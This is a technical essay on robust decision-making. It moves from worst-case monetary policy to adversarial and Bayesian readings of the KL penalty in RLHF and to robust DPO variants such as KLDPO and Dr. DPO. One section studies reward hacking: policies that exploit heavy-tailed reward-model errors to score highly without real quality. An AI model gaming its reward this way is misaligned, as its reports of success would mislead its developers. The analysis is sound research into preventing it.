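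Early work on robust monetary policy mostly found that a central bank unsure of its model should respond more strongly. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2000) reports this in most of its cases. One reason, which Sargent proposed in 1999, is that shocks may last longer than the bank thinks.

In Barlevy's simplified version, each period's disturbance is a fraction ρ of the last one plus something new. The bank must act before it sees the new part, and it offsets a fixed fraction of the last disturbance. If it knows only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the obvious choice is the midpoint, 0.7. That leaves an error of 0.2 times the last disturbance at either end of the range, but the disturbances themselves are much larger when they persist. Their variance is 5.3 times that of the new part when ρ is 0.9, and only 1.3 times when ρ is 0.5. High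 persistence is therefore the worse case, so the robust bank offsets 0.77 of the last disturbance.

A bank that gave even odds to 0.5 and 0.9 and minimized its average loss would offset 0.82, which is even more aggressive than the worst-case bank's response, so the worst-case rule alone does not explain the aggressiveness. Both banks lean towards the end of the range where errors cause larger losses.

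A KL penalty gives the adversary a further reason to choose persistent shocks. Shifting the average of one shock by 2.5 standard deviations has a divergence of 3.1 nats. Shifting 25 successive shocks by 0.1 each adds up to the same total but has a divergence of only 0.125 nats. Where shocks accumulate, a long run of small shifts therefore does far more damage for the same penalty. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, found this pattern in Laurence Ball's small model of monetary policy. The adversary makes independent shocks persistent, and the central bank responds by adjusting interest rates more aggressively. The robust rules do somewhat worse than the ordinary one if Ball's model is right and better if the feared distortions occur, so the aggressive policy still acts as insurance. The saver in the earlier example fears the same kind of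 persistence but protects herself by spending less.

### Is the worst case a belief?

The robust bank with a range from 0.5 to 1.5 behaves exactly like a bank that minimizes its average loss and assigns a 75 per cent chance to the weak effect and 25 per cent to the strong one. With those odds, Brainard's formula gives a full response. So an observer could reasonably say that the bank believes policy is probably weak.

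This reading has some mathematical support. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, show that in problems like the saver's, with quadratic payoffs and linear dynamics, a robust decision splits into two steps. In the first, the decision maker finds the best plan for a given forecast of the future, just as someone without doubts would. Doubt affects only the second step, in which she forecasts with the distorted model. If the adversary commits to its whole plan of shifts in advance, a saver who treats that plan as a fact about income makes the same choices as the doubter.

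But the decision maker does not have to state the distorted forecast. The saver can say she expects her wealth to be 301.1 next period and still plan as if it will be 300. Hansen and Sargent (2010) therefore write that such a consumer acts "as if" she holds the twisted probabilities.

The worst case also depends on what the decision maker stands to lose. In an example from Ilut and Schneider, climate models disagree about how far the sea will rise by 2050. A coastal homeowner values insurance as if a large rise were fairly likely, while someone with the same set of probabilities who would gain from the rise acts as if it were unlikely. The worst-case distribution is only the belief that would justify a particular decision, and the decision maker can work it out only by solving the problem first.

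### The Bayesian objection

The economist Christopher Sims sees that backwards order as a reason to use the method only as an aid to thinking. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he argues that a policymaker should state probabilities for the competing models and minimize expected loss. Worst-case rules can violate the sure-thing principle, and someone who reapplies them to each new set of choices may make decisions that no single set of beliefs could justify. Sims allows that people use shortcuts, but he wants stricter standards for a central bank than for someone buying a washing machine.

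He does see a use for the calculation, which produces a prior that the policymaker can inspect and either adopt or reject. The bank in the example would ask whether it has any reason to think a weak effect is three times as likely as a strong one. If the two seem equally likely, it should go back to 0.8x.

He also criticizes economists' choice of which doubts to study. The papers he discusses examine small errors in a model's coefficients or dynamics while taking much larger matters for granted, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run, or whether an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral once interest rates reach zero. Some of them also treat a rise in output above its normal level as no better than a fall below it. He worries that the word "robustness" will reassure people about the very uncertainties these papers leave out.

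Sargent answered part of this criticism in an interview with the economists George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, which the blogger himaginary (2012) quotes in *ロバスト制御理論とカリブレーション*. He attributed it to Sims's view that staying within a Bayesian framework with one model is much more convenient. He added that some of Sims's early work, on approximation errors, had a "min-max flavor" and helped inspire the research on robustness.

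Sargent gives a more substantial defence in another passage from the interview, which appears in a separate post by himaginary (2012). He and Hansen restrict the adversary to errors that the decision maker would have trouble detecting in the available data, which rules out many silly priors. Sargent describes a race between learning and discounting. If the evidence will take decades to expose an error, and the decision maker cares mostly about the next few years, it makes sense to prepare for the error now. He also says that one can recast a robust decision in Bayesian terms "ex post", by finding a prior that would have led to it.

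This works better against some objections than others. The complaint about the sure-thing principle applies to the KL ball but not to a multiplier objective with a fixed θ, which satisfies the principle by Strzalecki's theorem. The complaint applies again if the decision maker recalculates θ for each new problem, as Hansen and Sargent recommend. Barlevy replies that, without objective probabilities, nobody can show that the worst case is too unlikely to matter, and that a preference for Bayesian rules is a matter of taste.

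The complaint about neglected doubts is harder to answer. An error can be both hard to detect and unimportant. The adversary in these models changes only probabilities, so if the economist has written down the wrong goal, doubt about the shocks won't correct it.

### Where the losses lie

A robust decision maker avoids the choice that loses most in the worst case, and sometimes that choice is inaction. In *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution*, Giannoni (2002) studied a central bank that wants to keep inflation, output and interest rates stable. The bank is unsure how strongly output responds to interest rates and how strongly inflation responds to output. In the worst case, outside shocks have particularly large effects on both inflation and output, so a robust bank generally moves interest rates more than a bank that is sure of both responses. It accepts less stable interest rates, which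 are less harmful, to limit the instability of inflation and output.

The same doubt can lead a decision maker to do more for one goal and less for another. In an example that Barlevy adapts from Giannoni's work, a central bank must trade off inflation against output without knowing how much output it must give up to lower inflation. In the worst case, lowering inflation by a point requires an unusually large loss of output. A robust bank therefore protects output more firmly and fights inflation less, which can look aggressive or timid depending on whether an observer is watching output or inflation.

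The same can happen when a language model chooses between a vague reply and a plain one. The hedge in the previous section was safe because its payoff was certain. Suppose instead that a vague reply is worth 1 to nine users in ten but −3 to the tenth, who must act at once and has nobody else to ask, while a plain answer is worth 0.5 to everyone. The vague reply has the higher mean, 0.6, so a non-robust objective ranks it first. At θ = 5, however, its multiplier value is only 0.42, so the robust objective ranks the plain answer first, at 0.5.

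## Is the ordinary KL penalty already a worst-case objective?

The KL penalty in the standard RLHF objective, expected reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀), can be interpreted exactly as a worst case, even though the objective has no explicit minimum over bad cases like the robust objectives so far. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) showed that for a single decision, maximizing reward minus a KL penalty gives the same policy as playing against an imagined adversary who changes the rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to sequences of decisions and to other penalties, and worked out which rewards the adversary may choose.

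### Deriving the adversary

Take a single prompt, and let the adversary subtract c(y) from the reward of each answer y. A negative c(y) raises the reward. Now consider the expression

Σ π(y) · c(y) − β · [Σ π₀(y) · exp(c(y)/β) − 1]

The first term is the average damage to the policy, and the second is a price that grows exponentially with the size of the cuts. To find the most profitable cuts, differentiate with respect to each c(y):

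π(y) − π₀(y) · exp(c(y)/β) = 0, so c*(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The expression is concave in c, so this is its maximum. Substitute c* back in and the bracket vanishes, because the policy's probabilities sum to one. What remains is β · KL(π ‖ π₀). This is convex duality, which rewrites a convex function of π, here the KL penalty, as the highest of many linear ones, one for each choice of c. The RLHF objective therefore equals

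minimum over c of { Σ π(y) · [r(y) − c(y)] + β · [Σ π₀(y) · exp(c(y)/β) − 1] }

The price is zero at the minimum, so Brekelmans and colleagues can replace it with a limit:

minimum of Σ π(y) · [r(y) − c(y)] over all c with Σ π₀(y) · exp(c(y)/β) ≤ 1

This limit doesn't depend on the policy, so the adversary chooses from a fixed set of reward functions. The objective is therefore a case of the maxmin rule, with an unknown reward in place of an unknown urn. A higher β enlarges the set, whereas a higher θ in multiplier preferences restricts the adversary more.

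The adversary cannot lower every reward at once. It lowers the reward of answers that the policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of those it gives less often. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world, where it earned 5 points for picking up a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. On a square beside the goal, the worst-case rewards were lower for moving to the goal and higher for moving towards the water. The adversary raises the reward for whatever the agent has learned to avoid, whether or not anyone believes that water might be good for the agent.

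### Two answers and an indifferent policy

Suppose the reference policy gives a direct answer half the time and a vague one half the time, the reward model scores them 1 and 0, and β is 1. The table shows what the adversary does to four possible policies.

| Chance of direct answer | Direct answer's reward after tampering | Vague answer's reward after tampering | Worst-case mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
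| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 1.61 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.31 | no upper limit | 0.31 |

The best policy gives the direct answer 73 per cent of the time, which matches the exact solution for RLHF. At that point the adversary cuts the direct answer's reward by 0.38 and raises the vague answer's by 0.62, which makes them equal. At 90 per cent, the vague answer has the higher reward after tampering, so the policy should give it more often. At 50 per cent, the adversary changes nothing and the direct answer still has the higher reward, so the policy should give the direct answer more often.

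This indifference holds for any number of answers. In the exact solution, the adversary subtracts β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from each answer's reward. This amount equals r(y) − β · log Z, so every answer is left with β · log Z. DPO uses the same identity, so the quantity it treats as an answer's reward is also the amount the adversary subtracts. Ortega and Lee point out that such indifference is a defining property of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It also explains why the policy randomizes. An agent that only maximizes expected reward never needs to randomize, but mixing answers is a hedge against this adversary, like tossing a coin to choose a colour for Ellsberg's unknown urn.

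### A hedge towards the reference policy

The reference policy is the only policy whose worst-case reward equals its ordinary expected reward. Regardless of what the answers contain, it corresponds to the sure thing in the earlier examples, and β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving away from it.

With two answers, the effect on the odds is simple:

trained odds = reference odds × exp(reward gap/β)

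Suppose the reward model again scores the direct answer one point higher and β is 1. If an evasive reference policy answers directly 10 per cent of the time, the trained model does so 23 per cent of the time. If a blunt reference policy answers directly 90 per cent of the time, the trained model does so 96 per cent of the time. If the reward model instead scored the vague answer one point higher, the penalty would keep the blunt model answering directly 77 per cent of the time. So the same objective, with the same worst-case reading, can preserve evasiveness or resist it. The reference policy is often the supervised fine-tuned model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the hedge usually favours the style of the fine-tuning examples.

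The KL penalty is cautious only in a limited sense. The policy gives up some expected reward to stay close to an earlier model, which may or may not avoid bad outcomes. The set of rewards the adversary can choose from also doesn't reflect anyone's actual uncertainty about the reward. The adversary can lower the reward for a single answer y by at most β · log(1/π₀(y)). With β = 0.1, that is 0.07 for an answer the reference policy gives half the time, and 1.4 for one it gives once in a million. Rare answers deserve some extra suspicion, because the reward model has probably seen few like them. But the limit is the same whether ten reward models agree or disagree about a rare answer, so methods that use such disagreement need a different objective.

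### The same formula as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the exact solution with no adversary at all. The reference policy is a prior over texts, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. In the two-answer case, prior odds of 1 to 1 and evidence that favours the direct answer by a factor of 2.72 give a posterior of 73 per cent. Write π* for this posterior. The RLHF objective can then be rearranged as

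β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the objective brings π as close as possible to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the same equivalence, so this interpretation is still in use. On this interpretation, the evasive model stays evasive because one point of reward is weak evidence against a strong prior, not because of any aversion.

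Korbak and colleagues have a good argument for their reading. The penalty prevents the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring texts. They say this collapse would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should keep its variety and its usable measure of uncertainty. Doubt about the reward can't explain why the penalty would still be wanted in that case. However, "evidence" is a loose word here, since nobody has observed anything with likelihood exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

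We can't tell the two readings apart by watching the trained model, because for a given reward, reference policy and β, both assign the same probability to every answer, much as the doubtful saver and the patient one had the same spending plan. The adversary also isn't unique. Brekelmans and colleagues show that when the reference policy is uniform, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy (a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability) leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the set of rewards it is robust against.

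The two readings have different implications for developers. If the penalty expresses doubt about the reward, it should shrink as the reward model improves, and disappear once the doubt is built into the reward. If the reference policy is a prior worth keeping, the penalty should stay. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes close to testing this. With an ordinary reward model, the policy trained with a KL penalty did much better against human responses than the one trained without it, but with a reward model trained to be pessimistic, the policy without the penalty did better. This favours the doubt reading, though not decisively, because a win rate is based on comparing individual answers and would miss a loss of variety. A better test would also measure variety and calibration, on tasks where a program can check the true reward.

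Both readings may also overstate what the explicit penalty does in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. At the same divergence, training with the penalty gave a higher reward-model score but not a higher true reward.

### Errors too large for the adversary

Under the worst-case reading, the policy is guaranteed to earn at least the value of the regularized objective for any reward function in the adversary's set. The guarantee may not hold if the true reward lies outside that set, and the adversary's reductions in reward grow only with the logarithm of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

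Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference policy produces an answer whose score is 1,000 points too high once in a billion tries, and one whose score is a million points too high once in a billion billion. A policy that gives the first answer 1 per cent of the time gains about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives the second answer once in 100,000 tries gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though almost all its answers are ones the reference policy would have given and its true quality is no better.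 In the second example, with β = 1, the adversary lowers the overrated answer's score by about 30 points, when that score is a million too high.

The result is more hopeful when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. Lowering β then raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points.

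So catastrophic failure of this kind seems unlikely with those models, and a bounded reward would rule it out. The assumption that reward errors are independent of true quality is shakier. Earlier experiments found that optimizing harder against a reward model eventually lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain RLHF's success.

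### A stronger penalty

Bounded rewards don't remove the problem entirely. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak even then, and propose adding a chi-squared penalty based on

½ · Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)²

Squaring the ratio penalizes large departures from the reference policy much more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL penalty can let an answer become about 22,000 times as likely as before, while the combined penalty limits the increase to roughly 11 times. Huang and colleagues chose chi-squared because it bounds how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the answers on which the model was fitted. Their method changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π₀(y). In the adversarial reading, the cut becomes β · (z + log z),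 up to a constant shared by all answers, so it grows with the ratio itself.

They illustrate the difference with four answers. In a version with ten comparisons, the reference policy gives a decent answer 50 per cent of the time, a bad one 40 per cent, and each of two rare ones 5 per cent. The true rewards are 0.5 for the decent answer, 1 for the first rare answer and 0 for the other two. By bad luck, the comparisons include neither rare answer, and the fitted reward model mistakes each for the other. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, the policy chooses the worthless rare answer 94 per cent of the time and has a true average reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. With the combined penalty, it chooses that rare answer 26 per cent of the time and the decent one 72 per cent, for a true average of 0.36. A larger β would have prevented the KL policy's poor result here, but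 Huang and colleagues prove that in a harder version no β gives DPO a good result.

The experiment used a one-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the new method won 56.5 per cent of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8, which is no real difference. After four passes, the new method won 48.0 per cent and DPO won 38.0. With four passes and β ten times smaller, the new method won 51.6 per cent and DPO won 0.5. The new method's stronger penalty therefore made a difference when training ran for more passes, and a much larger one when β was also smaller.

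The chi-squared penalty can also hold a policy back too much. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared the KL and chi-squared penalties as rules for choosing among up to 1,024 sampled answers. The KL rule weights answers exponentially by their score, and the true quality of its choices rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. The chi-squared rule weights answers linearly, which avoided the fall, but quality stopped improving early. The paper's method moves between the two rules for each prompt, depending on how the top scores are spread. It reached higher peak quality than the chi-squared rule without the later decline, but its estimate of the spread can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

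The evasive reference policy answered directly 10 per cent of the time. With a one-point reward for directness and β = 0.1, the model trained from it answers directly more than 99.9 per cent of the time under the KL penalty, but only 72 per cent of the time under the combined penalty. The 72 per cent limit holds even if the reward model is entirely accurate and users want the direct answer.

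## What does a worst case over preference data teach a model?

The ordinary KL penalty implicitly trains a model against an adversary that changes the rewards. A trainer who distrusts the preference data can add another adversary that changes the comparisons. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly compares this to robust control, in which an engineer guards against errors in the assumed behaviour of a machine. Here the trainer guards against shifts in what people prefer. In the simplest case, the model just learns less from the comparisons and stays closer to the reference policy, whatever that policy is like, so it won't necessarily be cautious, as the analogy suggests it would be.

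### How KLDPO works

Xu and colleagues call their KL-ball version of DPO KLDPO. Exponential tilting gives the adversary's worst reweighting of the comparisons, with the loss in place of negative utility:

weight of a comparison ∝ exp(loss/θ)

The algorithm computes the DPO loss for every comparison in a batch, converts the losses into weights that sum to one, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. In the larger experiments, each batch held 128 comparisons spread over several processors, so the implementation collects the losses from all the processors before computing the weights. Otherwise each processor would compute weights from only a handful of comparisons, and the weights would be very noisy.

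The trainer sets θ directly and never computes the radius. If the example weights stay fixed during each gradient step, the algorithm minimizes θ · ln(average of exp(loss/θ)), which is the multiplier objective. So KLDPO is derived from constraint preferences but in practice trains with multiplier preferences.

Xu and colleagues also propose a version based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. This version lets the adversary alter the comparisons as well as reweight them. In practice, it adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the text's numerical representation changes slightly.

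In both versions, the adversary raises the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the human choice, not how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose one comparison concerns a dangerous drug dose, and the model already gives the human choice a 95 per cent chance. Another concerns comma style, and the model gives the human choice only a 30 per cent chance. At θ = 1 the comma comparison gets 3.2 times the weight of the drug comparison, and at θ = 0.1 about 100,000 times. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that preference labels can be systematically wrong, in which case focusing on high-loss examples may not help.

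Robustness also slows the rate at which estimates improve with more data, at least in the proven bounds. For a simple class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in plain DPO's estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons. For KLDPO they prove only a rate of n^(−1/4). Going by these bounds, halving the error takes four times as much data with DPO and sixteen times as much with KLDPO. The KLDPO bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially as the multiplier θ falls. If the maximum loss is 0.69 and θ is 0.005, a value they use, the factor is about 10^60, which makes the bound useless for any real dataset.

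The slower rate may come from the proof method. Xu and colleagues call a better rate an open question, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) gives both a "slow rate" and a "fast rate" proof for a related KL-robust method.

### Shrinking the log-odds

What the objective teaches is easiest to see when the policy can treat every prompt separately and the trainer knows what share of people prefer each answer. Let p be the share who prefer a direct answer to a vague one, and let s be the share the model predicts. In DPO the prediction comes from the policy itself:

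ln(s/(1 − s)) = β · ln[π(direct)/π₀(direct)] − β · ln[π(vague)/π₀(vague)]

The loss is −ln s when a person chooses the direct answer and −ln(1 − s) when a person chooses the vague one. The multiplier objective is therefore

θ · ln[ p · s^(−1/θ) + (1 − p) · (1 − s)^(−1/θ) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

p · s^(−1/θ − 1) = (1 − p) · (1 − s)^(−1/θ − 1)

and taking logs gives

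ln(s/(1 − s)) = θ/(1 + θ) · ln(p/(1 − p))

The objective multiplies every log-odds of preference by θ/(1 + θ). If 80 per cent of people prefer the direct answer, the odds are 4 to 1. At θ = 1 the log-odds halve, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the model learns a rate of 67 per cent. The adversary shifts the data to the same rate, so the model's prediction exactly matches the worst case.

Plain DPO would give the same policy if the trainer multiplied β by (1 + θ)/θ. The table shows the results for β = 1 when 80 per cent of people prefer the direct answer. Training starts from one of the previous section's two reference policies, either the evasive one, which answers directly 10 per cent of the time, or the blunt one, which does so 90 per cent of the time.

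| θ | Learned preference for the direct answer | Equivalent β in plain DPO | Direct answers, evasive start | Direct answers, blunt start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 80% | 1 | 31% | 97% |
| 3 | 74% | 1.33 | 24% | 96% |
| 1 | 67% | 2 | 18% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 11 | 11% | 91% |

More doubt makes the first model more evasive than plain DPO would, because it started out evasive. If instead 80 per cent of people preferred the vague answer, plain DPO would reduce the blunt model's direct answers to 69 per cent, but with θ = 1 they would fall only to 82 per cent. The formula depends only on the preference rate, the reference policy, β and θ, not on what the answers say. More doubt also doesn't make the model pessimistic in the sense defined earlier, because the distorted number is a prediction of which answer people will choose, not the probability of a bad outcome.

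Constraining the adversary to a KL ball gives the same formula, with θ set by the radius, until the ball is wide enough for the adversary to make the two answers equally popular. For an 80 per cent majority, this happens at a radius of 0.22 nats. At any larger radius, the best policy is the reference policy, and the comparisons have no effect. With the multiplier objective, the policy still learns a little from the comparisons at any positive θ.

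### One label per pair

Most preference datasets record a single choice for each pair of answers. The chosen answer's observed share is then 100 per cent, so its log-odds are infinite, and multiplying them by θ/(1 + θ) leaves them infinite. With enough training, a fully flexible policy would fit every recorded choice as completely under KLDPO as under DPO. The adversary can only reweight choices that appear in the data, so it can't introduce the possibility that someone else would have chosen differently.

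Some ambiguity sets limit how strong a preference the model learns. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) let an adversary flip up to a share ρ of the labels on each pair, which adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model agrees with the recorded choice. They prove that if ρ is below one half, the optimal predicted probability of the recorded choice is 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the model learns a 95 per cent preference from a single choice, whereas plain DPO would keep pushing it towards 100.

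For a single pair, this adversary is the same as one limited by total variation distance, the smallest share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Xu and colleagues mention a concurrent method by Mandal and colleagues that applies total-variation sets to the preference data as a whole. Such an adversary can move a fixed share of probability, and it does the most damage by moving it all to the highest-loss comparison it can reach. Under a KL penalty, the adversary spreads its extra weight more gradually.

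The formula can also fail because a real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can't adjust its behaviour on each one separately. Suppose the model gives the human choice an 88 per cent chance in each of 99 comparisons, but has learned nothing yet from one unusual comparison, which it puts at 50 per cent. If comparisons with the same error pull equally hard on the parameters, the unusual one supplies about 4 per cent of the total pull under plain DPO and 92 per cent under KLDPO with θ = 0.1. KLDPO may then move the model further from the reference policy on similar prompts than plain DPO would. That is useful if the comparison represents a neglected group of users, but harmful if someone clicked the wrong button.

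### Are KLDPO's gains just a smaller departure?

Xu and colleagues tested KLDPO in three settings. In the first, GPT-2, a small, old language model, completed short openings from a dataset of emotional texts. A classifier scored how fearful and how angry each completion was, and the training preferences gave 90 per cent of the weight to fear. Plain DPO did best when the test preferences resembled the training preferences, but got much worse as they moved towards anger. The robust methods stayed stable across the range and beat DPO under the shift. The shrinkage formula would predict much the same, since a model that has learned to sound less fearful should lose less performance when people want anger.

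The second setting used a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, trained on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers separately for qualities such as honesty and coherence. KLDPO and the Wasserstein version beat DPO on all five test objectives, including ones the model had trained on. That is a bit surprising, because robustness normally lowers performance when the test matches the training data. One explanation is that the plain DPO models had overfitted, so anything that slowed their training would have helped.

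The third setting used prompts from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset. The untuned model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest formed the comparison. Xu and colleagues then ran the trained models on six public benchmarks. KLDPO's largest single gain over plain DPO was in mathematics, with the biggest model. However, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, was the only benchmark on which KLDPO beat plain DPO by at least five points at every model size. Xu and colleagues compared KLDPO only with other trained models, but *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) lists the untuned models' scores from the same public leaderboard.

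| Llama model | Untuned | Plain DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.53 (θ = 0.1), 0.56 (θ = 0.05) |
| 3 billion | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.74 (θ = 0.005) |
| 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 (θ = 0.01), 0.72 (θ = 0.005) |

KLDPO mostly avoided damaging performance on IFEval. Plain DPO lowered the three-billion-parameter model's score by 19 points, while KLDPO left it unchanged. With KLDPO, the same model's scores on the other five benchmarks were all within 0.02 of the untuned scores, whereas DPO cut its mathematics score from 0.17 to 0.08. NVIDIA's *Model Information*, which reproduces Meta's figures, gives slightly higher untuned IFEval scores of 59.5, 77.4 and 80.4 per cent under a more lenient scoring rule, so the untuned baseline is unlikely to be a fluke.

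The training settings point the same way. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01 for all the Llama models, which is a very weak penalty, a tenth of what they used for GPT-2. If the shrinkage formula held exactly, KLDPO with θ = 0.1 would match plain DPO with β = 0.11, which is an ordinary setting, and θ = 0.005 would match β = 2.01. (Whether so low a θ is a reasonable amount of doubt is a separate question.)

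Each pair has a single label, so the formula doesn't hold exactly here, but the weights can limit the departure in another way. Suppose β = 0.01 and θ = 0.005, and training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer by 10 on one pair but hasn't changed them on another. The losses differ by only 0.05, yet the unchanged pair gets about 17,000 times the weight. A pair whose loss is slightly lower than the rest therefore has almost no influence on training until the other losses fall too.

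Some results fit this explanation less well. At eight billion parameters, the model trained with more doubt ended up further from the untuned model's IFEval score than the one trained with less. KLDPO also raised the eight-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 0.19 to between 0.22 and 0.24, while plain DPO lowered it to 0.03. The mathematics scores are weak evidence, though, since the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 0.01 on the same benchmark, presumably because of how it formats its answers. Stopping DPO earlier didn't help the smallest model, which scored 0.48 on IFEval after two, four and six passes through the data.

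Jian and Yang trained the same three Llama models with plain DPO for one pass over different data, also scored by ArmoRM. The models scored 51, 62 and 75 per cent on IFEval. At the largest size, plain DPO did as well as the better of the two KLDPO runs, but at the middle size it was 12 points behind.

Most of KLDPO's advantage on IFEval probably comes from staying closer to the starting model, but similar benchmark scores can't prove that two models behave alike. A fairer test would be to raise β in plain DPO until both methods had the same KL divergence from the reference policy, then compare them on preferences that neither was trained on. If KLDPO still did better, its advantage would come from which comparisons it emphasizes.

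### Dr. DPO tilts the other way

KLDPO gives extra weight to the choices of people who disagree with an 80 per cent majority, whether they want something different or made mistakes. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is concerned with mistakes. Its method, Dr. DPO, weights each comparison by exp(−loss/θ). The adversary in this method maximizes the log-likelihood of the data, so it picks the distribution that the model already fits best. That makes it a best case, although the paper describes it as the worst case.

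In one example, two comparisons have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and the second is mislabelled. At θ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives almost all the weight to the first comparison, whereas KLDPO would give almost all of it to the mislabelled one.

Reversing the sign in the same derivation shows that, for a flexible policy and known preference rates, Dr. DPO multiplies the log-odds by θ/(θ − 1) when θ is above 1. At θ = 2, an 80 per cent majority becomes 94 per cent. At θ = 1, the default Wu and colleagues recommend, any majority becomes a certainty. This is correct if everyone prefers the direct answer and a fifth of the labels are errors, but if a fifth of people really do prefer the vague answer, the trained model no longer reflects their preference.

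Wu and colleagues tested the method on a public set of about 170,000 dialogues, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters and swapping the labels on some of the training pairs. With 40 per cent of the labels swapped, GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for plain DPO. With no labels swapped, the figures were 56.7 and 54.4. Dr. DPO did better with corrupted data than with clean data, which is odd and suggests that the win rates are fairly noisy. At the 40 per cent level, Dr. DPO also ended slightly closer to the reference policy than plain DPO, with a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32. The flexible-policy formula predicts the opposite, so it is a poor guide to how far a real model moves in a limited training run.

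In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared Dr. DPO with an adversary that distorts only the preference rates. They argue that a ball around the whole data distribution is too conservative, because it lets the adversary put weight on prompts that hardly anyone would send. Their adversary can shift a preference rate q by up to √(ρ · q(1 − q)), where ρ is the radius of a chi-squared ball. With ρ = 0.1, a flexible policy learns a preference rate of 67 per cent from an 80 per cent majority, about the same as KLDPO at θ = 1. It learns no preference from a 60 per cent majority, because the adversary can shift the rate to an even split. If a pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1, so the allowed shift is zero and the method becomes plain DPO.

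They trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, on preferences that they reversed with some probability, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The win rates, with a range for their own method because they tried several radii, were:

| Preferences reversed | Dr. DPO | Plain DPO | Kim and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.9 | 43.8 | 40.3 to 43.2 |
| 30% | 38.8 | 36.2 | 33.3 to 35.2 |
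| 60% | 25.5 | 27.0 | 28.0 to 29.0 |

When Kim and colleagues reversed 60 per cent of the preferences, the share favouring the better answer fell from 80 to 44 per cent. Most preferences then favoured the worse answer, and the method that learned least from them did best. When most preferences favoured the better answer, the order was the opposite, with Dr. DPO first. The differences are only a few points, and when a reward model scored the answers instead, Kim and colleagues' method with its smallest radius came first on clean data too. Still, the judged results are what one would expect if the methods differed mainly in how strongly they follow the majority.

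The same paper has one of the few examples of how robust training affects the content of answers. Kim and colleagues trained a Llama model to write rules that decide which women in an Indian maternal health programme get a phone call from a health worker. When asked to favour midday calls for people registered through a charity, the plain DPO model gave points for two time slots, 10:30 to 12:30 and 12:30 to 3:00, while the robust model used only the later slot. When asked to favour young and elderly women, both models also gave points for low education, but only the plain DPO model added points for low income.

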